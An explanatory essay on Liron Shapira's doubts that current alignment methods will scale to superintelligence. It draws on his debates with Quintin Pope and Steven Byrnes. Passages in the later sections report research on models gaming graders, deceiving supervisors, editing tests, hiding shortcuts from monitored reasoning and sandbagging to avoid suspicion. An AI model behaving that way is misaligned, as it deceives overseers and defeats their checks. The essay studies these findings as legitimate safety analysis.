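# Liron Shapira's argument that current alignment methods will not scale to superintelligence

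## Who is Liron Shapira, and which alignment methods does he doubt?

Liron Shapira is a software entrepreneur and angel investor who hosts *Doom Debates*, an interview show about whether advanced AI will wipe out humanity. He doubts that current methods of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or humanity as a whole want, will work on a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every task. His background is in computer science and startups, not alignment research, and in late 2023 he was running Relationship Hero, a counselling company. As a student in 2007, he discovered the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned since the early 2000s that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, and he has followed them since. He launched the show in 2024, and Play Podcasts listed 167 episodes by early June 2026.

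Most of Shapira's case comes from Yudkowsky. In *Talking AI Doom with Dr. Claire Berlinski & Friends*, a 2026 online symposium, Shapira told his audience that everything he was about to argue came from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In *Who Was Liron Shapira BEFORE Doom Debates?*, an interview that the podcaster Theo Jaffee recorded in December 2023, he rated his grasp of the theory as undergraduate-level compared with Yudkowsky's. Shapira mostly contributes exposition, along with a long record of presenting the argument to people who reject it.

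Shapira's P(doom), his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, was about 50% in both 2023 and 2026. He told Jaffee 50% by 2040, but by June 2026, when he interviewed Kevin Zhu in *He Leads a Top AI Research Program*, he had moved the date to 2050 to allow for the next breakthrough taking an extra decade. In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, recorded later that month, he defined doom as the permanent loss of more than 99% of all future value. He also put the chance of such an outcome by the early 2030s at 40%, which means that most of the risk he sees through 2050 falls in the next few years.

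These are rough numbers, and he told Jaffee that "10 to 90%" would express his view as well as 50% does. He defends giving a number by arguing that anyone who finds 50% absurdly high would also find 0.01% absurdly low, and so must settle somewhere in between. This is a better argument against tiny estimates than for his own. He doesn't press it much further, and he considers 12% a sane estimate.

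### How developers shape a model

Programmers write ordinary software line by line. Shapira told the symposium that with a language model, they write only a loop that runs trillions of times. Each time, the program reads some data, tries to guess it, and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Nobody writes down the resulting behaviour, and Shapira thinks this helps explain why nobody knows how to control it.

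That loop is pre-training. Suppose the data includes a forum post that begins "My landlord has kept my deposit and". The network assigns a probability to every word that might come next, and the loop shifts the parameters to make the word the tenant wrote more probable. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the right word, which is about 2.3 for a probability of 10% and about 0.7 for 50%. This is imitative learning, and it produces a model that can continue almost any text. The model is not yet much of an assistant, because if a tenant asks it for help, it may well continue with a second tenant's complaint, since forums are full of those.

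Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains the imitator to answer questions. The model writes two replies to the tenant. One names the legal deadline and suggests a written demand, and the other offers vague sympathy. A human rater picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any reply a score r. In the standard version, the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))), so if A scores one point higher, raters should prefer it about 73% of the time. The developers then train the assistant to write replies that score highly, which are the replies the reward model predicts people will approve of. This works well as long as people approve of the right things.

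Constitutional training replaces much of the human rating with a written set of principles. If the tenant now asks for a letter threatening to report the landlord's family to the immigration authorities, the model drafts it, criticises the draft against a principle that forbids intimidation, and writes a firm but lawful letter instead. Developers then train on the revised version. In a further round, an AI judge takes over the role of RLHF's human raters, using the same principles to choose between pairs of replies. The AI company Anthropic has written a constitution of this kind for its Claude models. In a May 2026 debate with Mike Israetel, who expects superintelligence to treat people well, Shapira compared the document to carefully asking a genie for the wisdom to make better wishes later. He didn't object to the intention, but he thinks the company has no reliable way to make a superintelligence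 hold to it.

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on answers scored by a program instead of a human rater. For example, if a landlord owes 2% simple interest a year on a $1,200 deposit held for eighteen months, the program awards the model 1 for answering $36 and 0 for any other number. For code, the program can run tests. Developers use RLVR to make models good at mathematics, programming and long computer tasks. The method avoids human raters' errors, but it works only where somebody can write the check in advance, and it rewards any result that passes, regardless of how the model reached it.

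Interpretability research tries to infer a model's reasoning or aims from its internal workings, rather than to train the model. In the deposit sum, a researcher would look for the internal numbers that represent the interest rate and the period, and check whether the model multiplied them or reached 36 by a shortcut that would fail on the next sum. Alignment researchers want this because RLHF, constitutional training and RLVR mostly grade a model's outputs, and two models can give the same output for different reasons. Shapira told Israetel that the field had only begun to understand what goes on inside these systems, and Israetel agreed, though he disputes most of Shapira's case.

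### The goal engine

Shapira thinks that underneath the polite conversation, developers are building a system that takes any goal and finds actions that bring it about. He called this a goal-to-action mapper in 2023, outcome steering at the 2026 symposium, and a "goal engine" with Israetel.

Shapira uses chess to illustrate a goal engine. A chess program starts from the outcome it has to reach, a won position, and works out which move to make now to get there. Programs have done this better than any human for decades. The same program is useless outside chess because the physical world has vastly more possible moves and outcomes, and people still outperform programs there. A goal engine does in the physical world what a chess program does on the board. It takes a goal G and returns the available action that makes G most probable. A chess program's G is always a win and its actions are legal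 moves, while a goal engine's G could be a profitable company or an empty planet.

No real system does this perfectly. Shapira's reference point in 2023 was AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that draws the best possible inference from its evidence and then picks the best possible action. No actual computer could run AIXI, and he places humans far below it. He told Jaffee that a physicist from 1800 could have understood relativity if someone had explained it, so the century it took people to discover it shows how slowly they find ideas they are able to understand. The brain also runs on about twenty watts, and he sees no reason an engineered system should stop at the brain's level of ability.

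He also draws a lesson about prediction from chess. A weak player can't predict a strong program's next move but can confidently predict who will win. When Shapira put this to Lumpenspace, a pseudonymous advocate of faster AI development, Lumpenspace answered that a mouse could reason the same way about a human and would conclude that the human was bound to win at taking cheese. This is a good reply, because chess has a built-in goal that the world lacks. We could be confident that a superintelligence will achieve its goals without knowing what they are, so Shapira needs a separate argument about what those goals will be.

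In his argument to Israetel, Shapira compared an AI to a Porsche, whose engine can take the driver anywhere while the steering determines where. He holds that nearly all of an AI's intelligence is likewise general skill at finding paths to objectives, and that its good character is just the direction in which that skill is steered. He had made a related point to Jaffee in 2023, arguing that the machinery for achieving goals is enormous but the description of a goal may take only a few sentences, so a tiny change to the description can direct all that machinery toward a terrible outcome.

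When Israetel objected that ChatGPT refuses some of his requests, Shapira described the part that does the refusing as a relatively tiny module. Taken literally, that is mostly wrong. Companies do attach separate filters to their products, but RLHF and constitutional training alter the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skill. Separating skill from aims is more accurate as a description of function, since the ability to find a flaw in a bank's software is equally useful to a security team and a thief. This leaves open whether training can make a model reliably keep using its skills for good aims as those skills grow.

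### Three claims about alignment

At the LessOnline conference in Berkeley on 6 June 2026, Shapira defended a broader case in three steps: godlike superintelligence is coming soon, developers won't align the first ones, and even a world with aligned ones would end in disaster. Only the second step concerns alignment methods, so refuting it would weaken his case without bringing his P(doom) to zero. He doubts that today's methods will work on stronger models, but he doesn't claim that they fail on current ones. In 2023 he granted that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was aligned for the work it could do, and in May 2026 he said that current systems do much more good than harm. His doubt about stronger models rests on three independent claims.

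Shapira argues that people cannot grade what they do not understand. He told Jaffee that an expert could correct GPT-4's answers, as a teacher corrects a pupil, because the expert knew the subject better. But a system that plans better than its graders will produce plans that merely look good to them, and training will then favour whatever looks good. By then Shapira had already argued about this picture of AI with Quintin Pope, a researcher far more hopeful about alignment. Two and a half years later, at LessOnline, he made the same point using the example of a student who gets an A by spotting clues in the test and never learns the subject. The claim would be much weaker if checking a superhuman plan turned out to be far easier than devising one.

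Shapira also holds that the friendliness of present models is only weak evidence about far stronger systems. In the Zhu interview, he predicted that research on the personalities of today's models would stop mattering, because later systems will do whatever achieves their goals. But when Jaffee mentioned a former pessimist who had grown more hopeful because RLHF was working well, Shapira said a small shift in that direction was reasonable. He has conceded more since 2026, when using capable, obedient coding agents changed his mind. The opposing view is that character and competence develop together in training, so a long run of well-behaved models should be substantial evidence about later ones.

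Shapira's remaining claim is that neither inspecting models nor handing alignment research to AI will produce better tools before they are needed. He says AI companies are doing something like psychoanalysis when they try to look inside their models and vouch for their morals. He has no more faith in having one aligned AI align a slightly smarter one, and so on. That idea is close to Superalignment, the programme OpenAI announced in 2023 and ended in 2024. His argument depends heavily on timing. He told Zhu that AI able to improve itself well beyond human level was probably less than ten years away. He said he would start to like the odds with a hundred years and plenty of retries.

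## Why does he expect human feedback to fail on a superintelligence?

In October 2023, Shapira spent eighty minutes on Twitter arguing with Quintin Pope about whether RLHF would work on a superintelligence. His show, Doom Debates, released the recording on 25 March 2026 as the episode *AI Alignment Is Solved?!* Pope was then an alignment researcher in the fifth year of a doctorate at Oregon State University. He opened by saying that RLHF, together with training on human demonstrations, had probably solved alignment already. He allowed that he might be wrong about how machine learning works, and that alignment could still be very hard.

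### The DNA string

Shapira began with a case where feedback works. If GPT-4 writes something that supports Hitler, any rater can see the problem and mark the answer down. He then asked Pope to imagine a later model that outputs a string of DNA, and a rater who has to decide whether to put it into an organism. The rater can't tell what the DNA will do and says yes. The organism infects people and looks harmless, so the rater is still content, but two days later everybody dies.

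Shapira mistakenly called this organism a gene drive. A gene drive spreads through inheritance over many generations, whereas he was describing something more like a contagious virus with a delayed effect. The wrong term doesn't undermine his argument, because a reward model learns from raters' mistakes as readily as from their sound judgements.

Even very good raters may not be enough. Suppose a system can produce a million candidate strings for a cure, a thousand of them are deadly, and experts catch 99.9% of the deadly ones. That leaves one deadly string that the experts miss. A system that picked at random would propose it about once in a million tries, but training pushes the model towards whatever scores highest. If the experts rate that string above every real cure, the system will propose it.

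That is doubtful, because a real cure can look excellent too, and Shapira gave Pope no particular reason to expect the deadliest string to look best. The danger is much greater if the system already has an aim that its raters would reject, because it can then search for harmful strings that look good. So the DNA example relies on Shapira's picture of AI as a goal engine and doesn't establish it.

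The example also doesn't distinguish approval in training from approval in use. A rater who approves a bad string during training teaches the model something false, but nobody has built the organism yet, and developers who notice the mistake can retrain the model. The irreversible harm comes when somebody acts on the advice. A careful laboratory would run trials first, and a trial of a few weeks would catch harm that was delayed by two days. The system would have to foresee the trial and design the organism to pass it. Shapira thinks a superintelligence could do this but current models can't.

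Shapira doesn't say at what level of ability the change would come. Two months after the debate, he told Theo Jaffee that he had asked Yudkowsky exactly when RLHF breaks down, which he listed among the small things he didn't understand. He found Yudkowsky's answers convincing. Still, a claim that feedback will fail above some unstated level is hard to test, because anyone who holds it can say that any well-behaved model is below that level.

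### Car suspension and training data

Pope compared alignment to car suspension. The suspension from a 1960s car would probably work badly in a modern high-performance one, but nobody concludes that suspension is an unsolved problem, because engineers have improved it along with the engines and will continue to. Pope thought alignment was on the same path. GPT-4 was more capable than the first InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model trained with human feedback, and also clearly better aligned. He saw no reason to expect a jump in capability so large that every alignment method would break.

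Shapira pointed out that this was more optimistic than OpenAI's position. When he pressed Pope on whether current methods would work on a superintelligence, Pope said they would probably work imperfectly, but well enough to avoid the extermination of humanity.

Suspension engineers can usually find a car's handling problems on a test track and fix them in the next version. If alignment methods also fail in visible and survivable ways, Pope is right that developers can keep adapting them. Shapira's DNA example is meant to show a failure that nobody sees until it is too late to adapt the methods.

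Pope's deeper objection was that the DNA model was unlikely to exist in the form Shapira imagined. He argued that a learning system gets good at something only if its data distinguish good performance from bad, and that people can at least partly interpret that distinction. To train a great poet, for example, developers need poems that people have labelled good or bad, or an experiment in which the AI tries out verses and records which ones make people cry. By the same reasoning, if developers have enough data to train a model to design organisms brilliantly, people should be able to use those data to tell it which designs are bad.

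A label can teach a model a skill without measuring the harm that skill could do. For example, lab results on which DNA strings help a virus enter a cell would make a model better at designing viruses, but people could read all of these results and still not know whether a finished organism was safe to release.

Game-playing programs also have training labels that are easier to understand than their actions. Shapira brought up AlphaZero, a program that learned chess without human games, and its successor MuZero, which learned without being given the rules. Pope correctly replied that the games a program plays against itself are training data too. The program scores each game and becomes more likely to repeat the moves that led to high scores. Anyone can understand the labels, which are wins and losses, but few people can judge the individual moves of a program that plays far better than they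 do. This doesn't matter in chess because the final score shows whether the moves were good, whereas the rater in the DNA example learns the outcome only after the release.

Pope expected that by about 2028 AI could be something like the best programmer in every language at once, because code is plentiful. Shapira asked whether the same system could copy a strawberry cell by cell. Pope said probably not, because biologists have little data or theory on how to do it, and he didn't expect AI to leap far ahead of the biotech industry.

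### Beavers and the Moon

Shapira thinks that reasoning can enable a mind to do things well beyond anything it was trained on. He asked Pope to imagine the two of them surveying the Earth a million years ago. They would see fish that are good at swimming and beavers that are good at building dams, because evolution trained them to do those things. An observer relying on that evidence would laugh at the idea that some species would one day fly to the Moon, where there is no air. Yet humans did, though evolution had never trained them on space travel.

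Pope said he would not have made that mistake. He would have looked at how animals learn and noticed that almost everything a beaver learns dies with it. A species that could pass on its learning would accumulate knowledge and progress far faster than evolution alone allows. On this account, humans reached the Moon through cultural learning, which removed that bottleneck. Their sudden advance is no reason to expect another one from AI, because a language model's training starts with humanity's accumulated writing and so doesn't face the same bottleneck.

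Shapira had anticipated the reply, and he didn't think textbooks explained enough. Cultural learning explains how engineers in the 1960s came to know so much, but it explains less well how anyone discovered something that was in no textbook. Using Einstein as a test case, Pope said he had a lot to work from when he found special relativity, including a sense of what physical laws tend to look like and the principle that they should be the same for different observers. Shapira answered that all the physical intuitions needed for a long chain of breakthroughs could fit in a pamphlet.

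Both descriptions of Einstein could be true. Shapira and Pope disagree about how much new ability a good reasoner can get from a small amount of data, and neither offered a measurement. In his closing statement, Shapira said he found Pope's account of the Moon landing the weakest part of Pope's case. Pope more or less agreed that it was relatively weak, and said there was "some mysterious stuff going on" in how far logical reasoning can take a system beyond its training data, but he kept his overall view.

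### The crux

Shapira thought the whole dispute depended on whether AI developers will produce a goal engine. He called this a "very load-bearing premise" and said alignment would look much easier without it. Pope agreed that such an algorithm must exist in principle, and that the right arrangement of bits in a large data centre would probably be one. Shapira argued that developers who came close would slide the rest of the way, but Pope didn't think anyone would arrive at it by accident. Pope also doubted that it would be more capable than the systems developers were likely to build instead.

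Pope thought this mattered less than Shapira did. Even if AI could reason far beyond its data, he said, the data would still determine what it used that reasoning for, as happens with people. Better generalisation would give a model abilities that nobody expected, but it would also help the model apply alignment feedback to situations that no rater had covered. A capable model that has learned not to help poison one person should not need separate training to refuse to help poison a city.

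Shapira never really answered this. He complained that Pope wouldn't accept his premise for the sake of argument, and the conversation moved on. He could have said that a model can learn different lessons from the same feedback. A model that generalises well may learn to avoid harm, or it may learn to avoid whatever its raters mark down. As long as the raters notice every harm, both lessons produce the same behaviour, and making the model more intelligent doesn't determine which one it learns.

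During the audience questions, Pope also argued that a simple overseer can guide a far more sophisticated learner. He said the human brain has a learning system and a much simpler steering system, which rewards some kinds of action and not others. People's values come from this arrangement, and their actions match what they find rewarding fairly well, though not perfectly.

Shapira replied that the simple part of the brain can do this because it gets repeated chances. A person does something, the reward system responds, and the person adjusts. He doubted that this would hold for a superintelligence, because its first serious mistake might be a burst of self-improvement (called FOOM in the field) that leaves no chance to correct it. Pope said he didn't expect FOOM, and the exchange ended there.

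Neither of them mentioned another reason the brain is an easier case than RLHF. Its reward system receives pain and hunger signals directly from the body, and a person can't easily reason those signals away. A human rater often has little evidence besides what the model has written.

At the end of the debate, Shapira said he had updated slightly because Pope had made it "a little less impossible to imagine" a future in which people survive. Pope put his P(doom) at 4%, against Shapira's 50%. Their disagreement about RLHF explains only part of that gap, because Pope also believes that a lone group with a misaligned AI would lose to a majority with vastly more computing power.

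### What models learn from their graders

Pope found chess-style planning frightening too. A planner that searches an enormous number of paths through the real world needs a test that perfectly separates helpful paths from harmful ones, and nobody knows how to write one. He was reassured by a trend away from such planners and towards models that imitate known good examples. Since then, AI companies have greatly expanded reinforcement learning, which treats whatever the grader scored highly as good.

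Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether this teaches a model to follow its grader instead of its developers. The team, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, studied four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run that was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. A model that follows its developers and one that follows its grader behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader.

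They generated thousands of fake news articles, memos and style guides, and trained two copies of each snapshot on them. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automatic grader preferred one way of building a list in Python and users preferred another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. The measure was simple:

gap = (how often the first copy uses a style that its grader likes and its users dislike) − (how often the second copy uses the same style when its grader dislikes it and its users like it)

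A gap above zero means the model follows the grader's preferences, and a gap below zero means it follows the users'. For most comparisons, the team converted the rates to log-odds so that changes would still be visible in styles the model already used almost always or almost never. The team trained the beliefs into the model because a model that reads about a grader's preference in its instructions may recognise a test and act accordingly.

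The grader's influence on the model grew during training, on average across fourteen sets of coding tasks, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a made-up European law. When the conflict was between two parties other than the grader, the gap between their influence changed much less. The growth in the grader's influence was clear on short Python problems and less certain on some longer tasks.

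The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish the job. The latest snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when those beliefs were reversed. For the earliest snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap had grown from 16 points to 78. It widened similarly on a second test, where the model could falsify reports to a regulator.

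This is good evidence that feedback can teach the wrong lesson, and that more training can strengthen that lesson. The late snapshot had learned from its documents what the leadership wanted. In one transcript the model recalled this, described its own plan as "explicit deception", and went ahead. This weighs against Pope's hope that better generalisation will make alignment feedback more effective. However, the evidence comes from one run of one model family, and mostly from short tasks.

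The experiment is much less relevant to Shapira's DNA string. Anyone can understand a broken promise, so the grader failed because it rewarded the wrong thing, and the 9% figure suggests that rewarding honesty would largely have fixed this. Shapira claims that people won't know which of a superintelligence's answers to reward.

The team found the same tendency in two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On a simple choice of Python style unrelated to cheating, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points to 86 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The models seem to have learned a general habit of pleasing graders as well as how to edit tests.

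People could try to compensate by reading a model's written reasoning as well as its answers. Google reported a problem with training on that reasoning in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Vincent Cheng (2026) on the forum LessWrong. In retrospect, the company examined a small training run, unconnected with any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also affected the model's written thoughts. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in those thoughts, but signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

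If the signs of cheating track the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. The penalty improved the model's wording much more than its behaviour. In a comparable run where the thoughts were no longer visible in this way, talk of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

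Shapira can take this as a small example of feedback making a model look better while it gets worse. Pope could reply that Google noticed the problem, found the likely cause and has a remedy, which is to keep the penalty away from the reasoning, and that suspension improves in the same way. The run doesn't show that the model set out to hide anything, since penalizing certain words makes them rarer even if the model has no plan. It also can't show whether developers would notice in time if the model were far more capable than they are.

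Models have already sometimes taken into account that a person might inspect their work. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic document on Claude Mythos, in which a model obtained the correct answers to a task without permission. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Since Anthropic caught this, the case is evidence that models will attempt such deception, but not that people can't detect it.

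A direct test of the DNA argument would need a judge who knows less than the model. Researchers could take questions whose answers they know, hide the answers from a weaker judge, and train a stronger model on that judge's ratings. If Pope is right about the brain, the model's answers should become more accurate even where the judge can't follow them. If Shapira is right, the judge's approval should keep rising after the answers stop getting more accurate. The gap in ability would matter a great deal, because a judge who can supervise a slightly better model may be useless with a vastly better one.

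## What does the friendliness of today's models show about stronger ones?

In early 2026, Shapira began to rely on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps). In thirty minutes, it finished a job that he thought would have taken him a whole weekend, then waited for its next instruction. He had expected trouble from AI this capable, so he invited Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned safety researcher at the Astera Institute, to help him work out what to conclude. Their conversation, from about February, is the episode *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*.

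Shapira conceded that it was "easier than I thought" for people to build agents that do what they want and then stop. He was becoming less convinced that even fetching a cup of coffee would push an AI towards optimising the whole universe. He said developers had found a way to build very useful agents that were aligned and corrigible, meaning that they accept correction. He called this a "slight update" but a significant one, though he was still a doomer and his P(doom) stayed about the same.

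The coffee example was a prediction about how competent agents would behave, and the first competent agents didn't behave that way. Shapira keeps the rest of his theory by expecting a later kind of AI to be the dangerous one. That is reasonable only if he has a separate reason to think the later kind will behave differently, and Byrnes offered him one.

### Imitation and goal-seeking

Byrnes, not Shapira, says that Claude's apparent niceness is no evidence either way about more powerful AI. He thinks an AI's character depends on how it comes to make good decisions, and he knows of only two approaches that work at scale. He put his own P(doom) at about 90%.

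Byrnes contrasts imitative learning with what he calls consequentialism, where a system picks actions for their results. He counts both reinforcement learning and planning as consequentialist. A cook who burns a hand and then avoids the stove is learning by reinforcement, and a cook who foresees the burn and puts on oven mitts is planning. Systems that learn by imitating people pick up human manners along with human skills. Byrnes expects consequentialist systems to be ruthless unless somebody finds a way to make them kind. He thinks a way exists, because the human brain works mostly by consequentialism and most people aren't ruthless, and he is trying to find it in his research.

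Shapira illustrated the ruthlessness with a toy model by Jaan Tallinn, in which a robot in a grid world has to push boxes to a finish line while a person holds a stop button. The robot has no personality, but a simple search finds that it scores higher if it runs the person over first, because then nobody can stop it.

Byrnes thinks today's models are mostly imitators, with a little goal-seeking added by RLVR. In pre-training, the model learns the right answer after every word it predicts. In RLVR, it may work for five minutes and learn only whether it succeeded, which is one bit of information. He also cited research in which a pre-trained model, given about a thousand tries, usually found the answer that its RLVR-trained version gave on its first try. Narrowing a thousand options to one takes about ten bits, so that is roughly what RLVR added. An untrained network might find the right answer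 once in 10^100 tries, which means pre-training supplies more than 300 bits.

Later work mostly supports him on this. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can raise performance more by choosing among strategies from the pre-training data than by improving them. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* that the strongest single pattern in the parameter changes accounts for over 99% of the gain in reasoning. About 8,000 numbers are enough to describe such a pattern in a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of nearly 17 million parameters.

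Even this thin layer can matter a great deal. If such a simple change can produce nearly all of a model's improvement in reasoning, a similarly simple one might alter its aims. Ten bits also isn't a fixed limit. With long enough training, a small model can learn to reliably solve some tasks that its pre-trained version never solved in any number of tries.

Byrnes bases his prediction about stronger AI on a thought experiment in which millions of models spend a century in a sealed data centre, inventing new sciences as humanity did, with no outside help. They would have to keep changing their own parameters, and with no human text about the new sciences to imitate, they would need another way to decide which changes to keep. If they kept whatever led to good results, Byrnes expects they would grow steadily more ruthless as their original niceness became diluted. If they used some other rule,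 he expects their mistakes would build up and make them stupider. He doubts that language models can invent sciences this way at all, and expects a different kind of AI to take over from them.

The weak step in Byrnes's argument is the claim that kindness would be diluted. If the models keep only ideas that pass a proof checker, that would favour correct mathematics, but Byrnes needs a further reason why it would also wear away kindness. He might say that kindness would drift because nothing in the process protects it, but that drift need not lead to ruthlessness unless ruthlessness helps with proofs.

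### Shapira's doubts about the limits of imitation

Shapira told Byrnes that the hypothesis was more likely right than not. In a *Live Q&A* on 24 April, he called Byrnes's explanation of why today's friendliness won't last "super convincing". But he isn't sure that imitation is as limited as Byrnes thinks. He argued that every mathematical proof uses the same small set of rules, so a model that has learned to imitate human reasoning one step at a time might be able to reason its way to almost anything. He also suggested that developers could make up for the missing long-term learning with a program that takes notes on the AI's work and starts another training run every few days.

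Byrnes admitted that he would have been surprised by how much language models can do. He allowed that a model might extend existing mathematics a step by inventing an important new concept. But he doubts that it could spend months building on that concept while holding it only in its context window, the text it can process at one time. So a single discovery wouldn't settle their disagreement.

If Shapira is right about this, it helps the optimists, because the further imitation can go, the more powerful AI can become while relying on the approach that Byrnes considers relatively safe. Shapira partly accepts this, and told Byrnes that he expected a few golden years of geniuses in a data centre who are happy to take orders. He compared current AI to an aeroplane, which flies well but needs air to push against. He thinks somebody will eventually build the AI equivalent of a rocket, which needs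 no air and can go much further.

### The driver and the engine

Many of the optimists Shapira debates accept that reinforcement learning can produce ruthless planners, but they expect a friendly model like Claude to stay in charge of the planning and reject any harmful plan. Shapira answers with the car comparison he also used with Israetel. The friendly model, trained on its constitution, is the driver, and the goal engine is the motor. He thinks the driver will become unable to supervise the motor as it gets more powerful. Even a driver who sincerely wants to follow the constitution may not understand where the car is going.

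In current models, though, one network does both jobs, so training that makes it better at planning may also make it better at detecting what is wrong with a plan. The analogy would fit better if developers attached a friendly language model to a separate, much stronger planner.

When a viewer, Will Lancer, called in to the April broadcast, Shapira gave a reason to expect some separation between an AI's intelligence and its goals. He described a benevolent AI that has to defend humanity against a hostile alien. To predict what the alien will do, the AI must be able to plan for the alien's goals as well as its own. This was his reason for the claim he had made to Jaffee, that an AI's goals are only a small part of it, which somebody could rewrite. Lancer asked why this wouldn't be equally true of people. Shapira said that it largely is, although people also have a lot of "cruft" that gets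 in the way of their goals. But a detective can think like a murderer with little risk of becoming one. The alien example shows that intelligence is flexible, but it doesn't show how easily anyone could change the goals it serves.

Shapira also uses the car to argue that misuse and competition are dangerous. Even if the driver is excellent, other people can copy the engine without the driver, and a bad car would be 99% the same as a good one. Byrnes told him that this was a different argument, and that an optimist would expect the good cars to protect everyone from the bad ones. Shapira replied that humanity would then be relying on the outcome of a battle between giants. Misuse and competition could be a serious danger even if alignment worked perfectly, so that danger is not evidence that RLHF or constitutional training will fail.

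### What a constitution leaves out

Shapira told Lancer that Anthropic's constitution does "a few percent of the work" of setting down what humanity wants. Part of the problem is that people don't know what they want. Most would say they want to be happy, but they might not choose never to be sad. He also thinks that any mistake in the document would be permanent in a superintelligence that nobody could switch off.

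A model could fix its own mistakes if it could recognise them, but Shapira thinks this works much better for abilities than for values. A failed test gives a model evidence that an ability needs improvement. To illustrate a mistaken value, he describes a boy who is kind by day and turns into a werewolf at night. When the boy examines his preferences, he finds that he likes helping people by day and biting them at night, and he sees nothing to correct.

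Lancer suggested that an AI would doubt its values once it knew they came from fallible humans. Shapira pointed out that people know evolution gave them their values, yet they don't feel obliged to have as many descendants as possible. This is a good answer to the idea that intelligence alone would make an AI humble, but it works less well against a constitution that tells the model to accept correction. Shapira said that accepting correction was hard to specify. He recalled that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had found a problem with simple versions of it, in which an agent that cares about being corrected may push people aside to find a developer who will correct it.

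Claude Code stops and waits, as Shapira had conceded two months earlier. A mistake in the constitution is permanent only if the model resists repair, and he had already said that current models are corrigible, meaning that they accept correction. He replies that companies can still intervene whenever something goes wrong, so their success with current models is weak evidence about a system too strong for them to control.

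### Alignment by default

Some people think ordinary training will probably be enough. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an alignment researcher, argues that alignment is turning out easier than expected and that models such as Claude Opus 3 are thoroughly good. The philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog, who has debated Shapira, puts the chance of avoiding catastrophic misalignment by default at 70%. He argues that developers train a model on a lot of text and reward it when it does things they like, and that the natural result is "a creature we like". Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, quotes this argument at length in a rebuttal.

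Human writing is full of examples of kindness and honesty, so a pre-trained model already has these ideas. Developers only need to train it to act on them, rather than define goodness from scratch. If the model learns a whole character in this way, it should also apply that character to tasks that nobody thought to include in its training.

Bentham's Bulldog puts the overall risk of extinction from misalignment at 2.6%, which he calls an insane level of risk. He multiplies five estimates: a 90% chance that superintelligence arrives, 30% that default alignment fails, 30% that better methods fail too, 40% that nobody shuts the AI down after a near miss, and 80% that it is then able to win. Most of his optimism comes from the last three estimates, not from friendliness by default. If the chance that default alignment fails were 70% instead of 30%, the result would still be only about 6%.

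Harms disputes that today's models are friendly. He cites Microsoft's early chatbot Sydney, the flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Grok. He put this to the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who agreed that earlier models were "not agentic" more than they were nice. Shapira's experience with Claude Code therefore matters more, because Claude Code is an agent and still behaved well. Harms believes that such models look friendly only because they are too weak to do much damage.

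He also argues that if slaveholders had used RLHF, their AI would have learned to defend slavery. That is a fair criticism of training on approval, but it is about whose values the AI learns. At LessOnline, Shapira accepted a definition of alignment as doing whatever the user wants, and the slaveholders' AI would be aligned by that definition.

### Is the goal engine an attractor?

At LessOnline, Shapira gave a broader reason to think that friendliness won't last. It was a new version of the claim Pope had rejected, that developers who came close to building a goal engine would end up building one. He asked the audience to imagine a universe without life, and someone predicting that chemistry would eventually produce things that copy themselves and spread everywhere. Life was an attractor, a state that a system tends to reach from many starting points. He thinks superintelligent programs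 that seize resources and make successors are another. He said that some agents may be nice to us, but others will spread like weeds.

An audience member named Ishan objected that a new network starts out blank, so it has no wish to kill anyone that training could cover up. He said that when Claude lies about its code, it does so because developers accidentally trained it to. He also said that predicting an event as large as the origin of life requires evidence. Shapira began to reply that someone could have made an argument with the same structure as his before life began, but the audience voted to move on.

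The claim that AI starts out blank is a good reply to anyone who thinks it begins hostile. It is a weaker reply to the attractor argument, because the first molecules weren't hostile either. Life spread because whatever copied itself became more common. But we can't infer from this comparison that AI will face the same kind of selection, or that selection would favour taking over. Ishan was right to ask for evidence, and the easiest place to look is training, where developers select some behaviours over others.

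Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, shows the basic idea. In its simplest form:

change in a trait's share = covariance of reward and trait ÷ average reward

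Suppose half of a model's answers sound confident, and these earn a reward 60% of the time while the others earn one 40% of the time. The covariance between confidence and reward is 0.05 and the average reward is 0.5, so if each answer multiplies in proportion to its reward, the share of confident answers rises by ten percentage points, to 60%. Confidence spreads because it correlates with being right, even though nobody rewarded confidence itself.

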